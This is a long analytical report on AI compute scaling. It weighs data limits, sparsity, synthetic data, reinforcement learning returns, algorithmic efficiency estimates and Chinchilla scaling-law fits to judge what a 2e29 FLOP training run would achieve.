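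Other work gives different advice. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), recommends adding passes over the data until the gains level off, and only then adding parameters. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds it best to increase passes and parameters at the same rate, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters close to 20. It also reports that, for a fixed stock of unique data, the loss stops improving beyond a certain amount of compute, and that any way of using more within the tested range makes the model worse. For a developer hoping to use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, that is the most worrying result in this literature. The same experiments show that a second pass keeps its value even for larger models.

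A run of 2e29 FLOP on 110 trillion filtered tokens would need a little over seven passes at the 20-to-1 ratio. If the developer divided the shortage equally between more passes and more parameters, it would need 2.7 passes and a model of about 110 trillion parameters. Neither option looks absurd given these experiments, but the largest model in the test above had 2.2 billion parameters, so applying the results here means extrapolating to models tens of thousands of times larger.

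### Why sparse models want more data

Sparse models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, such as an eighth at 8x sparsity. By Nesov's reading of the research, a model with 8x sparsity performs as well as an ordinary (dense) model trained with about three times as much compute, and one with 30x sparsity performs as well as a dense model trained with about six times as much.

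The saving increases the demand for data by about as much. Only the active parameters count towards training compute, so the same budget pays for more tokens, and the model has many more parameters to fill with what it learns from them. Nesov starts from the 40 or so tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3, and multiplies by three for 8x sparsity and by six for 30x. For a run of 2e29 FLOP, the ratios give these requirements:

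| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens needed | Multiple of 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20-to-1 rule | 20 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 4 |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 29 trillion | 1,150 trillion | 6 |
| 8x sparsity | 120 | 17 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 10 |
| 30x sparsity | 240 | 12 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 14 |

The last column uses Nesov's assumption that developers have up to 200 trillion unique tokens worth training on, perhaps half of them text. This is a guess, but 100 trillion text tokens is close to the 110 trillion that would remain after filtering as strict as FineWeb's.

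On these assumptions, the models of 2026 still have enough data, since a run of 1.3e27 FLOP with 8x sparsity needs 160 trillion tokens. The shortage starts in 2027, when a model would need 1.75 times the available stock. In 2028, a run of 2e28 FLOP with 30x sparsity would need 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times the stock. By 2031, a run of 2.2e29 FLOP would need 3,000 trillion tokens, or 15 times the stock.

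Nesov divides each shortfall equally between repetition and size, as in the example above. The 2031 model makes 3.9 passes through the data and has 48 trillion active parameters, instead of the 12 trillion that would be best with unlimited data. This rule of thumb comes from a loose reading of one paper, but it agrees well with the test by Lovelace and colleagues. The best model in that test was three times the size the ordinary law recommended and made about a third as many passes.

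The run can therefore go ahead without enough data, but the developer gets less benefit from the compute. Nesov's 2028 model uses 15 times the compute of the 2026 one. Its greater sparsity should make that equivalent to a 30-fold increase, but Nesov guesses that the data shortage reduces this to about 20-fold. A developer could also choose a less sparse model. For the 2031 run, a dense model at Llama 3's ratio would reduce the data shortfall from 15 times to 6 times, but it would lose the sixfold saving from sparsity.

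### Synthetic data

AI models can also write training data, and the supply then depends on compute rather than on what people have published. A model may not learn much from text that a similar model wrote, but Epoch AI argues that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, tests can check a program, and software can catch mistakes in a calculation. A developer can therefore generate many attempts and keep the good ones, which makes the data better than the model's typical output. Epoch AI thought language models might be able to judge research papers and stories in the same way, but a judge that makes mistakes will let some bad data through, however much compute the developer uses to generate it.

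Epoch AI also estimated the cost. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, using only text that the current one writes. Earlier research had found that letting a model reason step by step improves its answers about as much as ten times the training compute would, for ten times the inference compute. So the current model can write at the new model's level if it spends ten times the usual effort on each token. The new model has N parameters and trains on D tokens. Under the compute-optimal rule the current one is smaller by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training takes, so

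generation = 10 × 2 × (N ÷ 3.2) × D ≈ 6 × N × D

which is the same as the cost of training. Synthetic data would therefore double the compute that the new model requires. If total compute grows 4x a year, a doubling costs half a year, which is a small price for removing the data limit altogether.

The estimate is speculative. It assumes that a result about answering questions also holds for writing hundreds of trillions of tokens of varied text, and as of 2024 nobody had shown such a method working in pretraining a leading model. Developers used synthetic data for narrower purposes, as Meta did to train Llama 3.1 to handle long documents, languages other than English and software tools. DeepMind had gone much further with AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model, but in Go the rules determine who wins.

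A further risk is model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on the output of other models stagnate or get worse. A model's output contains too little of what is rare in human writing, so each generation trained on the last can lose more of that variety. Epoch AI considered it unclear whether filtering and step-by-step reasoning would prevent this, though it saw promising signs, and it left synthetic data out of its range. That seems right for a forecast, because the case for synthetic data is good where software can check the answers but much weaker for the general prose that makes up most of a pretraining dataset.

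*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes measuring such data by fitting a function that converts each derived token into an equivalent number of fresh tokens, so that a developer can put both into an ordinary scaling law. Measuring this conversion rate at large scale would narrow Epoch AI's range more than a better count of web pages would.

### Reinforcement learning as another use for compute

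Reinforcement learning needs far less human material for each FLOP. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and software checked the final answers. Training then made the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Each attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, so a single pass through the problems could produce up to about 12 billion tokens, and the researchers made several passes.

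Most of the compute goes into producing the attempts. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that in one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training took 11%. Since training takes three times as much compute per token, the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every one it trained on.

The supply of problems can still run out. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the model has no better attempt to learn from. Khatri and colleagues dropped these groups of attempts and permanently retired any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. As the model improves, the developer has to find harder problems that software can still check.

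The study, which took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, found that the returns follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the compute at which R has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

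The ceiling depends on the method. The researchers' combined recipe, ScaleRL, levels off at solving 61% of the test problems. A fix to numerical precision raised the ceiling of an earlier version from 52% to 61%, while many other popular techniques only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also raised the ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

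For ScaleRL, B is about 2, so a model needs only four times as much compute to go from a fifth of the possible gain to four fifths. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer changes something else, such as the model or the problems. These curves can't show the effect of a thousandfold increase. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, and that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the earlier part just as well. Predictions from either curve are highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and they are less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

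### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

The most pessimistic estimate of the returns comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar rate of improvement, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

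Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that the same gain would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, or 1,000,000 times more compute.

These poor returns didn't matter much at first, because developers were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, as Ord thinks they did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord concludes that cheap gains from reinforcement learning are almost over, and that developers will have to rely on inference, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

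Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this, including that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it objects that the evidence is limited, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Training methods have also improved. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used older method, though the comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Inference also gets cheaper quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that inference costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

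Inference can also feed back into training. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, check the results, and train the next model to reach them directly. The long reasoning is then closer to a source of synthetic data than to computation repeated with every use. Reinforcement learning can also teach skills that people rarely write down, such as recovering from a mistake in the middle of a long software task. Comparing slopes on one mathematics test does not measure these gains.

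The dispute matters a great deal for a run of 2e29 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 2.5e26 FLOP for pretraining, if xAI divided its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a developer kept pretraining at that level and used the rest of the run for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning compute would grow 800-fold. By Ord's estimate, that would be worth about as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining. Epoch AI suggests that better methods might double the slope, which would make it worth as much as a nearly 90-fold increase. Ord is probably right about o1 and o3, but the argument is weaker for methods developed since.

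Reinforcement learning also works better on a model with better pretraining, so it can't fully replace missing text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small models that learned chess from human games and then practiced on puzzles through reinforcement learning. The longer a model had pretrained, the faster it improved during reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. As the total training budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. But for larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed how many puzzles they solved at least once in 16 tries, and more pretraining often raised that number more. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable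 at things they could already sometimes do.

### How much compute now goes to it

In early 2025, when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A year later, some developers were using more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. Cursor, which makes programming software, did so for its coding model Composer 1.5, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold without changing the pretrained model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total compute at 85%. The rest had gone into Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

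Cursor is unusual because it started from a fairly small model that another company had paid for. The 85% may also include further pretraining on code, which Cursor did for the previous version. No leading developer has published its own figure. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. But OpenAI has since gone back to scaling pretraining as well. Cursor is also scaling pretraining, by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

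Spending a large share of compute on reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, but the number of tokens needed falls only with the square root of pretraining compute. If half of a 2e29 FLOP budget went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would still need about 580 trillion tokens at the 20-to-1 ratio. If 85% did, as at Cursor, pretraining would need about 320 trillion, or just under three passes through 110 trillion tokens of filtered web text. A model with 30x sparsity would still need about 1,100 trillion tokens at that 85% share.

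## The case that the increase would bring another large jump in ability

Training compute has already grown 10,000-fold once, between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was far more capable. That precedent is the main reason to expect a large gain in ability from a run of 2e29 FLOP, and Epoch AI relied on it when it suggested that equally drastic advances might follow by 2030.

### What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4

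Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the change in detail in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that could fully do an AI researcher's job. GPT-2 could sometimes write a paragraph that made sense, though the examples people saw were usually the best of several attempts. It could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3, in 2020, stayed coherent for several paragraphs, corrected grammar and wrote very simple code. GPT-4 could write and debug sophisticated code, and it beat most high school students on college entrance exams.

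Few tests can compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, because questions that GPT-2 could answer are trivial for GPT-4. One exception is the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Benjamin Todd reports in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that it was a few seconds for GPT-2 and a few minutes for GPT-4, very roughly a hundredfold increase. If the next 10,000-fold increase in compute had the same effect, the time horizon would be most of a working day.

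However, OpenAI changed more than compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. By GPT-4, it had also added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This makes models much more useful. In an OpenAI study that Aschenbrenner cites, raters liked a small model trained this way as much as one without this training that was more than 100 times larger. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a cleaner test of compute, because OpenAI used about 100 times more of it and nearly the same methods. That step covers about half of the 10,000-fold increase, measured in orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 was clearly better.

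METR's results for GPT-4 also show that a model can improve a lot without more pretraining. The pretrained model scored 5% on a set of tasks that require a model to act on its own. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and supporting software later raised this to nearly 40%. GPT-2 was a raw text predictor, while the released GPT-4 was trained as an assistant, so some of the difference between them is not due to scale.

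The training data improved too. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved scores as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped only as much as using 3.7 times more.

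Some of those improvements came after GPT-4, and the authors think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also point out that better recipes made very large runs possible by keeping training stable, a benefit that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture. Even so, their results make it hard to attribute the whole difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to compute.

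Most of the improvement in language models so far may be due to compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes the later training that made GPT-4 useful as an assistant.

### Adding up orders of magnitude

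Aschenbrenner credits progress to better methods as well as more compute. He measures both in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is one and a threefold increase is about half of one. Raw compute had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same. He estimates that compute contributed 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and algorithms contributed 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

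He expected another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude from compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms by the end of 2027. His best guess for the total was about 5, or 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That seems slightly high given his own figures. He considered 2 from compute very likely, and his best guess for algorithms was also 2, which makes 4. With that guess for algorithms, the total reaches 5 only if compute grows by 3, which he called plausible.

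He adds a third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that help a model use what it has already learned. Examples are reasoning step by step, using software tools, and working on a problem for longer. In 2024 a model could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning well, which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He estimates from an experiment with the board game Hex that 10,000 times more inference compute might be worth 1,000 times more pretraining compute.

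Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and concluded that another step of that size could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. An article in Lawfare calls the high school comparison the first "leap of faith" in the argument. The comparison is loose, since a student who does well on exams can also work on a project for weeks, and GPT-4 could not. But the forecast that models would improve by about as much again could be right even if no human age matches either model. Aschenbrenner also warned that progress could stall if developers ran out of data.

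Todd first published his essay in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He combines 4x annual growth in compute with a 3x annual gain from better algorithms, so effective compute grows 12x a year. He estimates that GPT-4 had about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2, and that a developer could repeat that increase by around 2028. The training run would take about 2e28 FLOP and cost about $6 billion, on a cluster costing about $60 billion.

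Todd's case relies less on effective compute than Aschenbrenner's does. Todd lists larger pretraining runs alongside reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions. He expects researchers to keep finding new ways to improve models every year or two, as long as compute and the number of researchers keep growing. He expects this growth to become harder to sustain after about 2028. Progress would then slow unless AI was already doing enough of the research, or earning enough money, to keep it going.

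In both arguments, the next jump would take a run smaller than 2e29 FLOP. Aschenbrenner puts it at 100 to 1,000 times the raw compute of GPT-4, and Todd at about 1,000 times. If the trends in raw compute and algorithms both continued until the end of 2030, a 2e29 FLOP run would have about 50 million times the effective compute of GPT-4. In orders of magnitude, that is 1.4 times the step Todd estimates between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Raw compute would grow by the same factor as it did between those two models, but researchers would have had almost eight years to improve their methods instead of four.

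### The same sum with the models of 2026

At 12x a year, effective compute takes 3.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, so counting from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level in late November 2026. Actual models were close to this trend but somewhat below it. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that Claude Mythos 5 used 1.3e27 FLOP, or 65 times as much as GPT-4. It came out 3.25 years after GPT-4, and if methods improved 3x a year, they would have become 36 times as efficient in that time. Multiplying the two gives about 2,300-fold growth in effective compute, compared with about 3,200-fold on the trend line. If Anthropic used as much compute again on reinforcement learning, the total would double to about 4,600-fold.

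A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute is also a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which combined a 10,000-fold increase in raw compute with four years of better methods. On Todd's figures, Mythos 5 is only about 60% of the way, measured in orders of magnitude, through a second step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would not be complete until spring 2028.

By METR's measure, the second jump in ability has already happened. In September 2026 the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people more than 16 hours. That is an increase of a few hundred times since GPT-4, compared with about a hundred times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Mathematics has changed just as much. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built to stay out of reach, lasted a little over a year before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it. OpenAI's models have also solved one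 of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and wrote more than 100 billion tokens in the process. So Aschenbrenner was right that models would learn to use far more inference compute, and the gain came sooner than his sum for effective compute alone would suggest. (At an 80% success rate, the time horizon is only about three hours.)

This is probably because much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which the 3x figure leaves out. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and about every four months after developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI made much of this progress on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o. By contrast, GPT-4.5 used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, mostly for pretraining, and Transformer says it was widely seen as disappointing.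 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used around five times as much training compute.

An earlier Mythos model scored well above the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and Todd says the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. Anthropic has not published the run's size and presumably also improved its methods.

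The last three years are good evidence that models improve by another large step when compute and methods improve together, but weaker evidence that more compute alone would be enough. An increase of about 65-fold in raw compute came with a jump that, going by the simple precedent, should have taken 10,000-fold. The precedent is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a given jump requires.

### How researchers measured 3x a year

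The 3x figure comes from the study by Ho and colleagues. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data.

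To allow for better methods, the researchers assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year. A model with N parameters trained Y years after the base year then performs like an older model with

effective parameters = N × e^(a × Y)

and the same goes for tokens, with a different rate b. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute improves at the combined rate, a + b. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted it. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7x a year, or anywhere from 1.8x to 6.3x, which people usually round to 3x.

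The ten best versions together gave a slightly faster rate, and the researchers extrapolated it over 2014 to 2023 to get a gain of about 22,000-fold. They caution that they never observed a gain that large. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text, since either one lets a model learn more from each token.

Another weakness is that the formula assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time. A company that can afford a large run may also have better researchers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of scale and skill. Parker Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower after correcting for this. Ho, reviewing his own study for Epoch AI in 2026, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

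Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4x a year and a study of falling prices that found about 3x. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the three figures measure different things. Prices, for example, reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any improvement in training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

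Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than 2-fold. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, made the model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. After adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, the researchers could account for about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

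They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. For most innovations the gain stayed about the same, but the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gained a larger advantage over the LSTM as compute grew. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss that small models can reach and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

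This happens when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−p for the old method and C^−q for the new one, where C is compute. Then

efficiency gain ∝ C^(q ÷ p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with scale, and a developer with little compute sees hardly any of it.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3e22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352x, a change in how developers split compute between parameters and data contributes 3.7x, and everything else contributes 2.6x. The first two changes matter more at larger scales, and together they make up 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain averages 2.1x a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.83x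 over the same period.

These figures are a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which the researchers calculate the gain. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. But the basic finding is plausible, and Ho and colleagues had warned that some gains might not appear at small scales.

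The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the starting point, which is a serious problem for the 12x calculation. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of sparse transformers that grow larger every year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency improves by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay about twice as efficient, so the measured improvement is zero. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so the largest gain in the historical record came before it. The average improvement of 3x a year from 2012 to 2023 therefore may not continue after GPT-4.

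Evidence from more recent models points to continued gains, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Patel and Han found gains of 1.57x a year between 2019 and 2025 when they changed data and recipe together. They expect this to be too low for large models, since some innovations only help at scale. Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence includes central estimates from 3x to 20x a year. It also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies gains of 2x to 5x a year. Ho's best guess in the review is 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

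The rate affects the comparison between the two jumps less than one would expect, because it applies to both. The table applies each estimate of the rate to the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Mythos 5, and the last column compares the two in orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute of Mythos 5 relative to GPT-4 | Share of the GPT-2 to GPT-4 step |
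|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 280x | 51% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 700x | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 2,300x | 57% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 120,000x | 63% |

Mythos 5 is a little over halfway through a second step, whichever rate is right. But the date when effective compute reaches 10,000 times GPT-4's is very uncertain. If compute grows 4x a year, effective compute reached that level in autumn 2025 if methods improve 10x a year, but won't reach it until 2028 if they improve 1.57x a year.

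### Better data, or better algorithms

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge also attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because the method works only once pretraining has made a model good enough to succeed at some tasks. He did see signs that new model designs and training methods were starting to contribute more.

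Some of the gains from data do not help the largest models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. It reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but a developer who wants to go beyond the best current model has no better model to imitate. Estimates that include distilled models therefore probably overstate how much a run of 2e29 FLOP would gain from better methods.

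Better filtering also has limits. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only up to a point.

### If compute grows more slowly

Multiplying 4x by 3x assumes that methods would improve just as fast if compute stopped growing. If many of the gains appear only at scale, that assumption is wrong, and slower growth in compute reduces both factors. In the extreme case, the whole 3x a year would come from growing compute 4x a year, so efficiency would rise as compute to the power of 0.79 (because 4^0.79 is about 3). The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 10,000-fold in that case.

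| Growth in training compute | If methods improve 3x a year regardless | If the whole gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.5x a year | 4.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 2x a year | 5.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 1.5x a year | 6.1 years | 12.7 years |

Todd considers the last row a real possibility after 2028. If ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, became the main bottleneck, each year chip production might grow by 20% and chips might improve by 30%, so total compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

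The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns, because compute also affects how quickly researchers find improvements. They need it for experiments, and some ideas can only be judged in a large model. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas help only large models. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had known how.

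Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. Such gains could continue for a while even if training runs stopped growing. AI systems that do research could also find improvements faster, though they would still need compute to test them.

If the best methods gain most at large scale, the forecast of another jump is less certain, but the case for very large runs is stronger, because a company that never trains a large model can't get the same result by waiting for better algorithms. A 2e29 FLOP run delayed from 2030 to 2033 would produce a better model if methods improve regardless of scale, since researchers would have had three more years to work on them, but about the same model if the gains depend entirely on scale.

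## The case that the increase would bring much less

The scaling law that researchers use to measure better methods also gives the main reason to expect little from a 2e29 FLOP run. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, it reads

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and L is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3. Even a perfect model could not get below 1.69. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data. Multiplying the number of parameters or tokens by ten only about halves the matching error.

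At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e21 (as for GPT-2) | 4.1 billion | 82 billion | 0.22 | 0.36 | 2.27 |
| 2e25 (as for GPT-4) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.84 |
| 2e29 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

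(These are losses for compute-optimal models, not for GPT-2 and GPT-4 themselves.)

Going from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's lowers the loss by 0.44, but going from GPT-4's to 2e29 FLOP lowers it by only 0.11. The typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from 10% to 16%, and then to 18%. Unlimited compute would raise it to just 18.5%. At GPT-4's scale, the loss is only 0.15 above its floor, a third of what the earlier step removed. Better algorithms can't lower that floor, because it is a property of the text.

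But each of these 10,000-fold steps also divides the reducible loss by about four, from 0.58 to 0.15 and then to 0.04. The next step would therefore remove about a quarter as much loss as the last one, but about the same proportion of the loss that remains. Much of the dispute over diminishing returns is about which of these measures matters, and the formula doesn't determine that.

### How much depends on the constants

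The published constants are wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and color of each dot in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts. They then fitted the formula again and matched the data much better. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped before it found the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Their margins of error were a sign of a mistake, because margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably did fewer than 500.

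The table compares the fits, again at 20 tokens per parameter. The last row comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web text, so its losses are not directly comparable with the others.

| Fit | Floor | Loss at 2e21 | Loss at 2e25 | Loss at 2e29 | Drop from 2e21 to 2e25 | Drop from 2e25 to 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
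| The same, without rounding | 1.69 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.25 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 2.29 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

With the corrected constants, going from GPT-4's compute to 2e29 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.07 instead of 0.11. That looks worse for scaling, but it also divides the reducible loss by about five instead of four, which looks better. The corrected floor is 0.12 higher than the original, a difference larger than the whole gain in either fit. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the floor, 0.03, is itself almost half of the 0.07 gain.

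All of these fits extrapolate far beyond their data. The models in the original experiments had at most about 16 billion parameters, and the largest fixed compute budget was 3e21 FLOP. GPT-4's compute budget is nearly 7,000 times that, and 2e29 FLOP is 67 million times. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs in the original data and predicting larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

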